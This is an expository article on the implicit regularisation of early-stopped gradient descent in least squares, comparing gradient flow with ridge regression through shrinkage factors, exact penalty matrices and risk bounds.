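# Gradient descent paths and ridge regression: the continuous-time comparison and its limits for stochastic gradient descent

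## Gradient descent, its continuous-time limit and the ridge penalty

Gradient descent is the standard way to fit a model with many parameters, or adjustable numbers, to data. It repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest, where the training loss is a function that measures how badly the model fits the training examples. Ridge regression fits linear models by adding to the loss a penalty proportional to the squared length of the parameter vector (an l2 penalty) and solving for the minimum directly. The penalty keeps the parameters smaller than the best fit to the training data would make them, which often improves predictions on new data. People who train with gradient descent have long gotten much the same benefit without a penalty by stopping before the loss reaches its minimum, which is called early stopping. Why does early stopping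 behave like an l2 penalty?

Roughly, gradient descent started from zero takes longer to reach long parameter vectors, so stopping it early favours short ones, as the ridge penalty does. Statisticians call this implicit regularisation because the preference comes from the algorithm rather than the objective. Least squares is the obvious problem for a more precise comparison, since both methods have exact solutions there.

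### Two paths that start at zero

Take $n$ observations of an outcome, collected in a vector $y$, and a matrix $X$ whose rows hold the features of each observation. A linear model predicts $X\beta$ for some coefficient vector $\beta$, and least squares looks for the $\beta$ that minimises the training loss

$$L(\beta) = \frac{1}{2n}\|y - X\beta\|^2 .$$

Gradient descent with step size $\epsilon$ begins at $\beta^{(0)} = 0$ and repeats

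$$\beta^{(k)} = \beta^{(k-1)} + \frac{\epsilon}{n} X^T(y - X\beta^{(k-1)}).$$

Moving $\beta^{(k-1)}$ to the left side and dividing by $\epsilon$ turns the left side into a rate of change. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, let the step size shrink to zero and get the differential equation $\dot\beta(t) = \frac{1}{n}X^T(y - X\beta(t))$, which they call gradient flow. Time in this equation is $t = \epsilon k$, the step size times the number of steps, so a hundred steps of 0.1 and a thousand steps of 0.01 both reach $t = 10$. Gradient descent is the forward Euler method, the simplest numerical method for solving that equation.

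How much does the smoothing cost? For the toy loss $\frac12(\beta-1)^2$, gradient flow stands at 0.632 when $t=1$. Ten steps of 0.1 reach 0.651, and a hundred steps of 0.01 reach 0.634. For least squares in general, Ali and colleagues quote a standard bound on the gap over the first $K$ steps,

$$\frac{\epsilon\,\|X^Ty\|}{2n}\left(e^{K\epsilon s_{\max}} - 1\right),$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $X^TX/n$ and $\epsilon$ is below $1/s_{\max}$. The bound vanishes with the step size over any fixed stretch of time. It also grows exponentially with elapsed time, which is far too pessimistic for long runs, since descent and flow end up at the same point. The flow is a convenience, in any case, and some work does without it: *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) treats the discrete steps directly, which lets the step size change along the way.

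Ridge regression minimises $L(\beta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\beta\|^2$, and the answer has a closed form:

$$\hat\beta^{\text{ridge}}(\lambda) = (X^TX + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^Ty .$$

Authors place the factors of one half differently, and a reader who overlooks this can get a $\lambda$ that is off by a factor of two. Under the convention used here, $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/t$.

The gradient descent path consists of the coefficient vectors at all stopping times, and the regularisation path consists of the ridge solutions for all penalties, from infinity down to zero. Both paths start at the origin and end at the same vector, even when there are more coefficients than observations and many vectors fit the training data equally well. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of $X$, so gradient descent started from zero stays in the span of those rows and converges to the minimum-norm solution,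 the shortest of the best-fitting vectors. Ridge regression tends to the same vector as the penalty goes to zero. It remains to compare the paths between these endpoints.

### Why the penalty strength is one over the time

With a single feature, the curvature of the training loss is the feature's average squared value, $s$. Starting from zero, gradient flow approaches the least-squares coefficient $b$, and the remaining gap shrinks exponentially at rate $s$, so at time $t$ the coefficient is $(1 - e^{-st})\,b$. Ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ returns $\frac{s}{s+\lambda}\,b$. The multipliers of $b$ are shrinkage factors, the fraction of the least-squares fit that each method keeps.

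Near the start, the gradient hardly changes, so by time $t$ the flow has reached about $st\,b$. Under a very heavy penalty, ridge regression gives about $(s/\lambda)\,b$. The two agree only if $\lambda = 1/t$. This choice also has the right units, because $\lambda$ is added to $s$ and $st$ is a pure number. With $\lambda = 1/t$, the ridge factor is $st/(1+st)$. At $st = 0.1$ the flow recovers 0.095 of the fit and ridge recovers 0.091. At $st = 1$ the fractions are 0.63 and 0.50, and at $st = 10$ they are 0.99995 and 0.91. The rule is therefore nearly exact for short runs and least accurate at intermediate values of $st$, and the flow always recovers somewhat more of the fit than ridge does.

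In one dimension, one could remove even that discrepancy by changing how time is matched to the ridge penalty, because both paths follow the same segment from 0 to $b$. With several directions of different curvature, as Ali and colleagues point out, no single matching makes the shrinkage factors agree in all of them.

There is a neater way to see why the two curves set off together and then drift. Zhu and Liu (2021), in *An algorithmic view of L2 regularization and some path-following algorithms*, showed that for a convex loss the regularisation path itself solves a differential equation. At a regularised solution the gradient of the loss and the gradient of the penalty cancel, so $t\,\nabla L(\beta) + \beta = 0$ when $\lambda = 1/t$. Differentiating in $t$ gives

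$$\dot\beta = -(I + tH)^{-1}\nabla L(\beta),$$

with $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. While $t$ is small the bracket is close to the identity and this is gradient flow. Later on $tH$ takes over, and the motion looks like Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature, only slowed down by a factor of $t$. Zhu and Liu accordingly describe the path as a hybrid of the two methods.

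The travel argument does not need a squared loss either. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, work with any loss $f$ that is convex and smooth, meaning that its gradient cannot change arbitrarily fast. Fix any comparison point $z$. Convexity guarantees that as long as $f$ is higher at the current iterate than at $z$, a sufficiently small step brings the iterate closer to $z$, and by an amount proportional to the difference in loss. Adding this up over the whole run from a zero start gives, for the iterate $\theta_T$ reached at time $t$,

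$$f(\theta_T) - f(z) \le \frac{1}{2t}\left(\|z\|^2 - \|\theta_T - z\|^2\right).$$

The l2-regularised solution $\theta_\lambda$, the minimiser of $f$ plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the squared length, satisfies a lookalike by definition:

$$f(\theta_\lambda) - f(z) \le \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|z\|^2 - \|\theta_\lambda\|^2\right).$$

The prefactors are equal at $\lambda = 1/t$, but the bracketed terms are not. From the first inequality, Paik and colleagues show that $f(\theta_T) + \frac{1}{4t}\|\theta_T\|^2$ lies between the minimum over $z$ of $f(z) + \frac{1}{4t}\|z\|^2$ and the minimum over $z$ of $f(z) + \frac{1}{t}\|z\|^2$. Only the upper bound is nontrivial. In the convention used here, the two minima correspond to penalty strengths $1/(2t)$ and $2/t$, which lie on either side of the matching rule $\lambda = 1/t$. The bounds are coarse, but they hold at every step for every smooth convex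 loss, with no assumption about the data.

### Risk, bias and variance

The aim is usually a small population loss, the average loss over all the data the model might be used on, of which the training examples are a sample. Suppose the outcomes obey $y = X\beta_0 + \text{noise}$ for some true coefficients $\beta_0$. The estimation risk of a method is the expected squared distance between its coefficients and $\beta_0$. Its prediction risk is the expected squared difference between its predictions and those of $\beta_0$, either at the training inputs (in-sample) or at fresh ones (out-of-sample). *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses excess risk, the population loss minus the lowest population loss that any coefficient vector achieves. For a linear model with the noise above, excess risk is equivalent to out-of-sample prediction risk.

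Risk is the sum of squared bias and variance. Bias is the error of a method's average answer over many possible training sets, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Suppose the true coefficient is 1, and the least-squares coefficient $b$ is right on average but has variance 1. Keeping a fraction $k$ of $b$ gives a risk of $(1-k)^2 + k^2$. The risk is 1 if we keep all of $b$, 1 if we keep none of it (all from bias), and 0.5 if we keep half, which is the optimum. Ridge regression keeps half at $\lambda = s$ and gradient flow at $t = 0.69/s$, so both can reach the optimum. These settings do not satisfy $\lambda = 1/t$, so that matching rule does not always pair the best point on one path with the best point on the other.

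Early work on the subject repeatedly led to this trade-off. It began in applied mathematics with Landweber (1951), *An iteration formula for Fredholm integral equations of the first kind*, a dissertation on potential flow around elongated bodies. Specialists in inverse problems still call gradient descent on least squares the Landweber iteration. *Theory and Methods Related to the Singular-Function Expansion and Landweber's Iteration* (Strand, 1974) studies a generalised form of it. Ali and colleagues credit Strand's paper with the idea of early stopping for ill-posed problems, in which tiny errors in the data can throw the exact solution far off.

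Neural network researchers came to early stopping through experiment. Morgan and Bourlard (1989), in *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, trained small networks on 64 noisy points and tested them on a second noisy copy of the data. Between 5,000 and 10,000 iterations, their largest network's accuracy rose from 47.2% to 91.1% on the training points and fell from 40.5% to 28.1% on the test points. They recommended stopping training when performance on held-out data no longer improves. The experiment was small, though the drop is well outside the noise they estimated.

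Friedman and Popescu (2004) made the link with ridge regression explicit in *Gradient Directed Regularization*. They plotted the ridge and gradient descent paths together for two features with correlation 0.9 and a least-squares solution of (2, 1), and found the curves nearly identical until close to the unregularised end. The path of the lasso, which penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, was very different. According to Ali and colleagues, Ramsay took the continuous-time view in a 2005 working paper, "Parameter flows".

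In *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning* (2007), Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto derive a stopping rule by comparing two descents from zero, one on the training loss and a hypothetical one on the population loss. The population descent moves toward the target function, and its remaining distance from the target is the bias. The gap between the two descents, which they call the variance, widens as training continues. For $m$ examples and a constant step size, their bound on the variance grows like $t/\sqrt m$ after $t$ steps, while the bias shrinks like $t^{-r}$, where $r$ measures how regular the target function is. Balancing the two means stopping after about $m^{1/(2r+2)}$ steps. For $r=1$, that is about ten steps with 10,000 examples and twenty with 160,000. They call their rates suboptimal, so the rule is better taken as a scaling law than as a recipe. They also note the rough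 correspondence $\lambda \sim 1/t$.

### Adding randomness

Computing the full gradient is slow for large data sets, so most people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a few examples, called a mini-batch. In *The Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Flow for Least Squares*, Ali, Dobriban and Tibshirani (2020) add and subtract the full gradient in the SGD update. This splits each step into an ordinary gradient descent step plus an error that averages to zero over the random choice of mini-batch.

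One-pass SGD uses each training example once. Each example has had no influence on the parameters when it is used, so its gradient is, on average, the gradient of the population loss. This is why one-pass SGD has guarantees on new data even in stochastic convex optimisation, the general problem of learning from samples of convex loss functions. In multi-pass SGD, the parameters already depend on the examples after the first pass, so later steps noisily descend the training loss instead. One-pass SGD also has no stopping time to tune, since the number of steps equals the number of examples. In the comparisons of Wu and colleagues, the initial step size provides the regularisation instead.

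### Four ways of being close

The claim that gradient descent "is close to" ridge regression can mean at least four things, which are not equivalent even in Friedman and Popescu's two-feature example. The table compares gradient flow at $t=1$ with ridge regression at $\lambda = 1$.

| Quantity compared | Gradient flow | Ridge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | (1.32, 1.23) | (1.03, 0.94) | 30% of the ridge vector's length |
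| Direction (angle from first axis) | 42.9° | 42.4° | half a degree |
| Training loss above its minimum | 0.116 | 0.529 | a factor of 4.6 |
| The same plus the penalty $\frac12\|\beta\|^2$ | 1.75 | 1.50 | 17% |

The two coefficient vectors point in almost the same direction but differ in length. The difference in length would not matter for a classifier that uses only the sign of $x^T\beta$. Whether the training objectives are close depends on whether the penalty is included.

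The table omits risk because the two curves do not determine it. If the true coefficients are (1, 1), the ridge vector is off by 0.07 and the flow by 0.40. If they are (2, 1), ridge is off by 0.97 and the flow by 0.71. Risk averages such errors over training sets, and the average can be lower for either method.

Even in large problems, the gradient descent and ridge paths can be close in one sense but not in another. They point at most 45 degrees apart for every smooth convex loss, by a theorem that Wu and colleagues cite. Yet Wu and colleagues prove that for some linear regression problems, ridge regression has a larger excess risk than gradient descent, even with the best possible penalty, by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size. A bound on coefficients, direction or training objective therefore doesn't give a bound on risk without a further argument, and for stochastic methods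 that argument is often the part that fails.

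## Least squares: the two paths side by side

With many features, the two shrinkage factors from the one-feature case apply separately along each of a special set of directions, so we can calculate the distance between the two paths exactly.

### Splitting the problem into directions

The directions come from the data. The matrix $\hat\Sigma = X^TX/n$ has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_p$, and the eigenvalue $s_i$ is the average squared size of the observations along $v_i$. Write $c_i$ for the coordinate of $\beta$ along $v_i$, and $b_i$ for the same coordinate of the minimum-norm least-squares solution. Multiplying the gradient flow equation by $v_i^T$ gives

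$$\dot c_i = s_i\,(b_i - c_i).$$

No other coordinate appears on the right, so a problem with $p$ features falls apart into $p$ one-feature problems, each with its own rate $s_i$. The one-feature solution then holds for every coordinate:

$$c_i(t) = (1 - e^{-ts_i})\,b_i .$$

Putting the coordinates back together yields the solution that Ali and colleagues state in their 2019 paper,

$$\hat\beta^{\text{gf}}(t) = (X^TX)^+\left(I - \exp(-tX^TX/n)\right)X^Ty,$$

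where $\exp$ is the matrix exponential and the plus sign marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zero ones at zero.

In the same rotated coordinates, ridge regression keeps the fraction $s_i/(s_i + \lambda)$ of each $b_i$. Both methods shrink the directions with small eigenvalues most. This is sensible because the least-squares estimates are noisiest in those directions. If the noise in the outcomes has variance $\sigma^2$, the least-squares coordinate $b_i$ has variance $\sigma^2/(ns_i)$.

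### Why no single penalty will do

Suppose we want ridge regression to agree with gradient flow at time $t$ along a direction with eigenvalue $s$. Setting $1 - e^{-ts}$ equal to $s/(s+\lambda)$ and solving for the penalty gives

$$\lambda = \frac{s}{e^{ts} - 1}.$$

The matching $\lambda$ is close to $1/t$ when the eigenvalue $s$ is tiny and falls towards zero as $s$ grows. So unless all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, no rule that assigns one $\lambda$ to each $t$ can make the two solutions coincide for every $y$.

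Take a problem with eigenvalues 1, 0.18 and 0.01, and stop gradient flow at $t = 10$. The matching rule gives $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Eigenvalue $s$ | $ts$ | Flow keeps | Ridge keeps | Ratio | Penalty that would match the flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.909 | 1.10 | 0.00005 |
| 0.18 | 1.8 | 0.835 | 0.643 | 1.298 | 0.036 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 1.05 | 0.095 |

Choosing $\lambda = 0.036$ instead would match the middle direction exactly, but ridge regression would then keep 0.22 of the weakest direction, where gradient flow keeps 0.095. Among rules of the form $\lambda = a/t$, only $\lambda = 1/t$ matches the flow in weak directions, though it leaves a larger mismatch in the middle.

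How bad can the middle get? With $x = ts$, the ratio of the two factors is

$$\frac{(1-e^{-x})(1+x)}{x},$$

which is about $1 + x/2$ for small $x$ and about $1 + 1/x$ for large $x$. It never drops below 1, because $e^x \ge 1 + x$. Setting its derivative to zero leads to the equation $e^x = 1 + x + x^2$, whose positive solution is $x \approx 1.79$, and there the ratio reaches its maximum of 1.2985. The middle row of the table sits almost exactly at that worst point.

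Other directions reach the same point at other times. In this example, the strongest direction reaches it at $t = 1.8$ and the weakest at $t = 179$. At any given time, the two methods disagree mainly about the directions that gradient flow is partway through fitting. Ridge regression also distinguishes more gradually between strong and weak directions. Its factor rises from 10% to 90% over an 81-fold increase in the eigenvalue, compared with a 22-fold increase for gradient flow.

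The same comparison applies to kernel regression, which is least squares on a very large set of features that a similarity function defines implicitly. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) compares the corresponding pair of factors and finds that early stopping and ridge regression also follow different paths in this setting and generally give different predictors.

### The penalty that early stopping does solve for

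The last column of the table has another use. If each direction had its own penalty, set to $s/(e^{ts}-1)$, the penalised solution would agree with gradient flow everywhere. Collecting those penalties into a matrix gives a result of Ali and colleagues: at every time $t > 0$, gradient flow from zero is the unique minimiser of

$$L(\beta) + \tfrac12\,\beta^TQ_t\,\beta, \qquad Q_t = V S\left(\exp(tS) - I\right)^{-1}V^T,$$

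where $V$ has the eigenvectors as its columns and $S$ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. (For a zero eigenvalue, read the entry as its limit, $1/t$.) So a run of gradient flow on the plain training loss, cut off at time $t$, ends exactly where a certain penalised problem has its minimum. There is no approximation in this.

The plain ridge penalty at $\lambda = 1/t$ corresponds to the matrix $I/t$, which, unlike $Q_t$, penalizes all directions equally. The entries of $Q_t$ are never larger than $1/t$, so gradient flow always behaves like a lighter penalty than the ridge penalty the rule pairs with it. For small $ts$ the entry is roughly $1/t - s/2$, the ridge value minus half the eigenvalue. Once $ts$ is well above 1, the entry shrinks exponentially. In the table, the penalty on the strongest direction is about 2,000 times smaller than the penalty on the weakest.

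$Q_t$ also depends on the data, but only through the features, not the outcomes $y$. One could in principle compute it before collecting any outcomes, so it is a penalty in the ordinary sense and not merely a description of the answer after the fact.

Ridge regression is the Bayes estimate under squared error for a normal prior on the coefficients with equal variance in every direction. Ali and colleagues note that gradient flow is also a Bayes estimate, for a normal prior with covariance $(\sigma^2/n)Q_t^{-1}$. In the example, in units of $\sigma^2/n$, the ridge prior has variance 10 in each direction, while the flow prior has variances of about 22,000, 28 and 10.5. Few people would choose the flow prior, which is nearly flat in the strong directions and close to the ridge prior in the weak ones.

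The link to ridge regression comes from the form of $Q_t$, which approaches $I/t$ along directions where $ts$ is small. The existence of $Q_t$ alone proves little, since any method that multiplies each least-squares coordinate by some factor $g$ between 0 and 1 solves a penalized problem of this type, with penalty $s(1-g)/g$ along that direction.

### How far apart the coefficients can be

The bound on the ratio turns almost directly into a bound on distance. Along every eigenvector, the flow's coordinate is between 1 and 1.2985 times the ridge coordinate, so the difference between them is at most 0.2985 times the ridge coordinate. Squaring and adding over the directions gives

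$$\|\hat\beta^{\text{gf}}(t) - \hat\beta^{\text{ridge}}(1/t)\| \le 0.2985\,\|\hat\beta^{\text{ridge}}(1/t)\| .$$

Ali and colleagues state this in their 2020 paper as an average over the noise in the outcomes, where the root-mean-square distance is at most about 30% of the root-mean-square length of the ridge solution. Their proof also gives the bound for each individual data set. It requires no assumptions about the features, and the outcomes need not follow a linear model.

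The bound is tighter when $t$ is small or large enough. Let $s_{\max}$ be the largest eigenvalue and $s_{\min}$ the smallest nonzero one. If $t$ is below $1.79/s_{\max}$, no direction has reached the worst point yet, and the ratio for the strongest direction can replace 1.2985. If $t$ is above $1.79/s_{\min}$, all directions have passed the worst point, and the ratio for the weakest direction applies. For the three eigenvalues above, the bound is 4.7% at $t = 0.1$, 26% at $t = 1$ and 10% at $t = 1000$. Between $t = 1.8$ and $t = 179$ it stays at 30%. Real data sets often have eigenvalues that span many orders of magnitude, and for them the bound stays at 30% over most of the useful stopping times.

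The actual distance is often smaller, because reaching the bound requires a least-squares solution concentrated near $ts = 1.79$. If the least-squares coordinates in the example are all equal, the distance at $t = 10$ is 19% of the ridge solution's length. Friedman and Popescu's problem with two correlated features comes much closer to the bound. Its eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, and most of the least-squares solution lies along the direction with eigenvalue 1.9, so stopping at $t = 1$ puts nearly all of the solution at $ts = 1.9$. This explains the 30% gap in the coefficient comparison at $t = 1$.

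The same 30% bound holds for predictions at the training inputs, because moving from coefficients to predictions multiplies the squared coordinate along $v_i$ by $s_i$ for both methods and so does not change the ratio in any direction. For new inputs, the covariance generally has different eigenvectors, so errors along different $v_i$ can combine or cancel, and we can no longer treat each direction separately.

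### Finite steps

Everything so far concerns an idealised descent with infinitely small steps. For actual gradient descent, the gap between $c_i$ and $b_i$ shrinks by the factor $1 - \epsilon s_i$ at each step. After $k$ steps of size $\epsilon$, the method keeps exactly

$$1 - (1 - \epsilon s_i)^k$$

of the least-squares coordinate.

In the direction with eigenvalue 0.18, 20 steps of size 0.5 also add up to $t = 10$. The remaining gap is $0.91^{20} = 0.152$, so gradient descent keeps 0.848 of the least-squares coefficient, while the flow keeps 0.835. With 100 steps of size 0.1, gradient descent keeps 0.837. In the other two directions, gradient descent with step size 0.5 differs from the flow by less than 0.0003.

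The general bound on the error of Euler's method, which grows exponentially with time, is far looser. When every least-squares coordinate has size 1 and the step size is 0.5, it allows descent and flow to be about 5,600 apart, while the true distance is 0.014. The exact factor shows that the gap between them grows until about $ts = 1$, where it is roughly $0.18\,\epsilon s$ times the least-squares coordinate for small steps, and then shrinks toward zero.

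Finite steps widen the gap between gradient descent and ridge regression. Because $1 - x \le e^{-x}$, gradient descent keeps at least as much of each least-squares coordinate as the flow, which already keeps more than ridge regression. In the 0.18 direction the ratio to ridge becomes 1.32, slightly above the limit of 1.2985 that holds for the flow. The ratio can approach 2 with a single step of almost $1/s$, which nearly reaches the least-squares coordinate, whereas ridge regression with $\lambda = 1/\epsilon$ keeps about half of it. The constant 1.2985 is therefore reliable for small steps, but not for a handful of steps near the stability limit.

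The exact penalty has a discrete version too. For steps below $1/s_{\max}$, Ali and colleagues show that the $k$-th iterate is the unique minimiser of the training loss plus $\frac12\beta^TQ_k\beta$, with

$$Q_k = V S\left((I - \epsilon S)^{-k} - I\right)^{-1}V^T .$$

With $t = k\epsilon$ fixed, $Q_k$ tends to $Q_t$ as the number of steps grows. In the example, the penalty along the direction with eigenvalue 0.18 is 0.032 for 20 steps of 0.5 and 0.036 for the flow. The condition on the step size matters because a larger step can overshoot the least-squares coordinate, and only a negative penalty reproduces an overshoot. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* extends the result to step sizes that vary between steps, replacing the power $(1-\epsilon s)^k$ with a product of one factor per step. The early-stopped solution is again the minimum-norm solution of a ridge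 problem with a separate penalty strength for each eigenvector.

### Recovering the penalty from trained models

If early stopping solves a penalised problem, we should be able to recover the penalty from the trained coefficients. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for doing this. At the minimum of a loss plus a penalty, the two gradients cancel. The method treats the early-stopped coefficients $\hat\beta$ as such a minimum and looks for the penalty whose gradient there is equal and opposite to that of the training loss $L$. For a quadratic penalty with matrix $\Lambda$, this means solving $\Lambda\hat\beta = -\nabla L(\hat\beta)$ for $\Lambda$.

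The method was tested on least squares, where the correct answer is $Q_k$. The data had 1,000 observations of 10 independent normal features, and gradient descent ran from zero on the full data set for 500 steps. A symmetric 10-by-10 matrix has 55 unknown entries, but one trained model gives only 10 equations. The test therefore combined equations from several models trained on the same features, each with newly drawn true coefficients and noise. Ten models were enough to recover the full matrix exactly.

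Since $Q_k$ comes from a theorem, this result mostly validates the estimation method. In a harder variant, each model stopped when its own training loss levelled off, so the stopping times differed and no single matrix was correct for all the models. The estimate moved steadily closer to the typical matrix as the number of models grew from 1 to 100.

Drawing new outcomes for the same features is only possible with synthetic data. With one real data set, the natural substitute is the bootstrap, which resamples the rows and retrains, but it did noticeably worse. Resampling changes the features, which changes the correct penalty, and when the outcomes contain little noise, the retrained models are nearly identical and add little information. When the noise standard deviation was below about 6, with true coefficients of typical size 3, the bootstrap estimate was further from $Q_k$ than a matrix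 of zeros.

Rudoler and colleagues also fitted a diagonal penalty from one trained model. It did not resemble $Q_k$, yet refitting with it as an explicit penalty, without early stopping, returned exactly the early-stopped coefficients. Reproducing the trained coefficients is weak evidence that a penalty is the right one, because ten unknowns can satisfy ten equations. The diagonal penalty is fitted to one set of outcomes, whereas $Q_k$ works for all of them.

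A single ridge strength, fitted at twelve points along a run of 1,000 steps of size 0.01, fell towards zero as training went on, in very close agreement with the theory. The features in this experiment make it easy to describe early stopping with one ridge strength. With 1,000 observations of 10 independent features, the eigenvalues should all lie between about 0.8 and 1.2. At $t = 1$ the exact penalty then varies only between about 0.51 and 0.65 across directions, so a single value can approximate it in all of them.

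A single strength does worse in the three-eigenvalue example. With equal least-squares coordinates, the strength that best matches the gradient at $t = 10$ is 0.015, and it accounts for only 40% of the gradient's squared length. Refitting with that strength would keep 0.40 of the least-squares coordinate in the weakest direction, about four times as much as the flow keeps. Refitting with the matching rule's value of 0.1 comes much closer to the flow, even though that value matches the gradient less well.

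Outside least squares there is no formula to check against, and a single ridge strength did poorly in the case Rudoler and colleagues tried. They trained classifiers of handwritten digits with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and which theory links to an l2-like penalty in linear models. One ridge strength explained only a small part of the leftover gradient. They then retrained ten networks from the same starting weights, replacing dropout with the fitted ridge penalty, whose strength was around one billionth. Median test accuracy was 98.35% with dropout, 97.85% with the fitted penalty, and 97.86% with neither.

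## Least squares: how the errors compare

To compare the risks of the two methods, suppose again that $y = X\beta_0 + \text{noise}$, where the noise has mean zero, variance $\sigma^2$ and no correlation between observations. Write $a_i$ for the coordinate of the true coefficients $\beta_0$ along the eigenvector $v_i$. A method with shrinkage factors $k_i$ then has estimation risk

$$\sum_i \left[ a_i^2(1-k_i)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\frac{k_i^2}{s_i}\right].$$

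The first term is squared bias and the second is variance.

Here are the multipliers of $a_i^2$ and of $\sigma^2/n$ for the three-eigenvalue example, again at $t = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Eigenvalue | Squared bias, flow | Squared bias, ridge | Variance, flow | Variance, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000002 | 0.008 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.18 | 0.027 | 0.128 | 3.87 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
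| Sum | 0.846 | 0.962 | 5.78 | 3.95 |

Gradient flow has less bias and more variance in every row because it always keeps more of the least-squares fit. Which method has the lower risk depends on the size of the signal relative to the noise. If the three true coordinates are equal, gradient flow has the lower risk at this setting when $a^2$ is more than about 16 times $\sigma^2/n$, and ridge regression does otherwise.

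### A bound for any feature matrix

How much can gradient flow lose? Ali and colleagues answer with two inequalities about a single number $x = ts$. One is $e^{-x} \le 1/(1+x)$, which follows from $e^x \ge 1+x$. Squaring it shows that the flow's squared bias never exceeds that of ridge regression with $\lambda = 1/t$. The other is

$$1 - e^{-x} \le 1.2985\,\frac{x}{1+x},$$

the bound on the ratio of shrinkage factors. Squaring this one shows that the flow's variance is at most 1.6862 times the ridge variance in each direction. So every term in the flow's risk is at most 1.6862 times the corresponding ridge term, and adding up the directions gives

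$$\text{Risk}\left(\hat\beta^{\text{gf}}(t)\right) \le 1.6862\;\text{Risk}\left(\hat\beta^{\text{ridge}}(1/t)\right)$$

for every $\beta_0$, every $t$ and every feature matrix, including those with more features than observations. In-sample prediction risk obeys the same bound, since it only multiplies each term by $s_i$.

The constant cannot be improved at matched settings. If $\beta_0 = 0$, there is no bias, and if all the eigenvalues equal $s$, stopping at $t = 1.79/s$ puts every direction at the worst point. This example is unrealistic because training only adds error when $\beta_0 = 0$.

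The ridge risk has no such bound relative to the flow's. With no noise and all the signal along the strongest direction, the ridge risk in the table is about four million times the flow's. This comparison is not quite fair, because without noise one would choose a much smaller ridge penalty. A fairer comparison uses the best setting for each method, and the theorem gives a bound in only one direction. Since it holds for every penalty, including the best one, optimally stopped gradient flow has at most 1.6862 times the risk of optimally tuned ridge regression.

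The argument extends to gradient flow on a loss that already includes a penalty $\lambda$. *Comparing regularisation paths of (conjugate) gradient estimators in ridge regression* (2025) bounds the prediction risk of this flow by that of ridge regression with penalty $\lambda + 1/t$, up to a small numerical factor. The bound follows from the same ratio as before, with $x = t(s+\lambda)$ in place of $ts$. Gradient descent with momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. For this method, *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping* (Wang, Zhou and Fu, 2022) lowers the constant to 1.54 by pairing time $t$ with ridge penalty $\lambda = 2/t^2$. This result requires the damping in each direction to stay just above the level at which the path would oscillate.

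### When no direction is special

Suppose now that $\beta_0$ is itself random and that its coordinates have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation. Statisticians call this a spherical prior. It says that the signal is no more likely to lie along strong directions than along weak ones. Let $\alpha$ be the variance of each coordinate divided by $\sigma^2/n$. Measured in units of $\sigma^2/n$, the average risk along one direction is

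$$\alpha(1-k)^2 + \frac{k^2}{s}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $k = s/(s + 1/\alpha)$, which is the ridge factor for $\lambda = 1/\alpha$. The same penalty is best in every direction, so under a spherical prior no method that multiplies the least-squares coordinates by fixed factors can beat tuned ridge regression.

Ali and colleagues use a Bayesian argument to reach the same conclusion for prediction at new inputs. If the prior and the noise are normal, the ridge solution with $\lambda = 1/\alpha$ is the posterior mean, and no estimator has lower average risk. The average risks of ridge regression and gradient flow depend only on the means and variances of the prior and noise, so gradient flow cannot have lower average risk than ridge under any other spherical prior either.

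It doesn't lose by much. Stopping at $t = \alpha$ and writing $x = \alpha s$, the flow's average risk along a direction is

$$1 + \frac{\left(1 - (1+x)e^{-x}\right)^2}{x}$$

times the ridge risk. The fraction peaks at 0.2147, near $x = 3.2$. The ratio of the two risks, with both methods optimally tuned, therefore lies between 1 and 1.2147. The upper end is pessimistic. All the eigenvalues would have to sit at the worst point together, and if they were all equal, a different stopping time would make the flow match ridge regression exactly.

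In the three-eigenvalue example with $\alpha = 10$, the best ridge penalty is $\lambda = 0.1$, which gives a risk of 13.57 in units of $\sigma^2/n$. Gradient flow has risk 14.24 at the matching time $t = 1/\lambda = 10$. Its lowest risk is 13.78, 1.5% above ridge's, at $t \approx 6.25$. The matching rule pairs points with similar risk, but the best stopping time can be well before $1/\lambda$ for the best $\lambda$.

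Ali and colleagues also computed the two risk curves for random features. Their first example has 500 observations of 1,000 independent normal features, with noise variance 1 and expected squared length of $\beta_0$ equal to 1. They varied $t$ and $\lambda$ over 200 values between $2^{-10}$ and $2^{10}$. At $\lambda = 1/t$, the flow's risk was at most 1.2164 times the ridge risk. The ratio of the two curves' minimum risks was 1.0036. When they paired solutions with the same expected squared length, the ratio of the risks never exceeded 1.0050 along the path.

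In the other settings, which included correlated features, heavier-tailed features and more observations than features, the ratio reached 1.4158 under the matching rule but only 1.0371 under matching by length. Matching by length plausibly does better because the flow at time $t$ always acts like a lighter penalty than $1/t$, and pairing by length removes that offset. Ali and colleagues had no theorem for how close the curves become under matching by length. All these experiments used a spherical prior, for which tuned ridge regression is ideal, so they give little evidence about problems in which the signal favours some directions.

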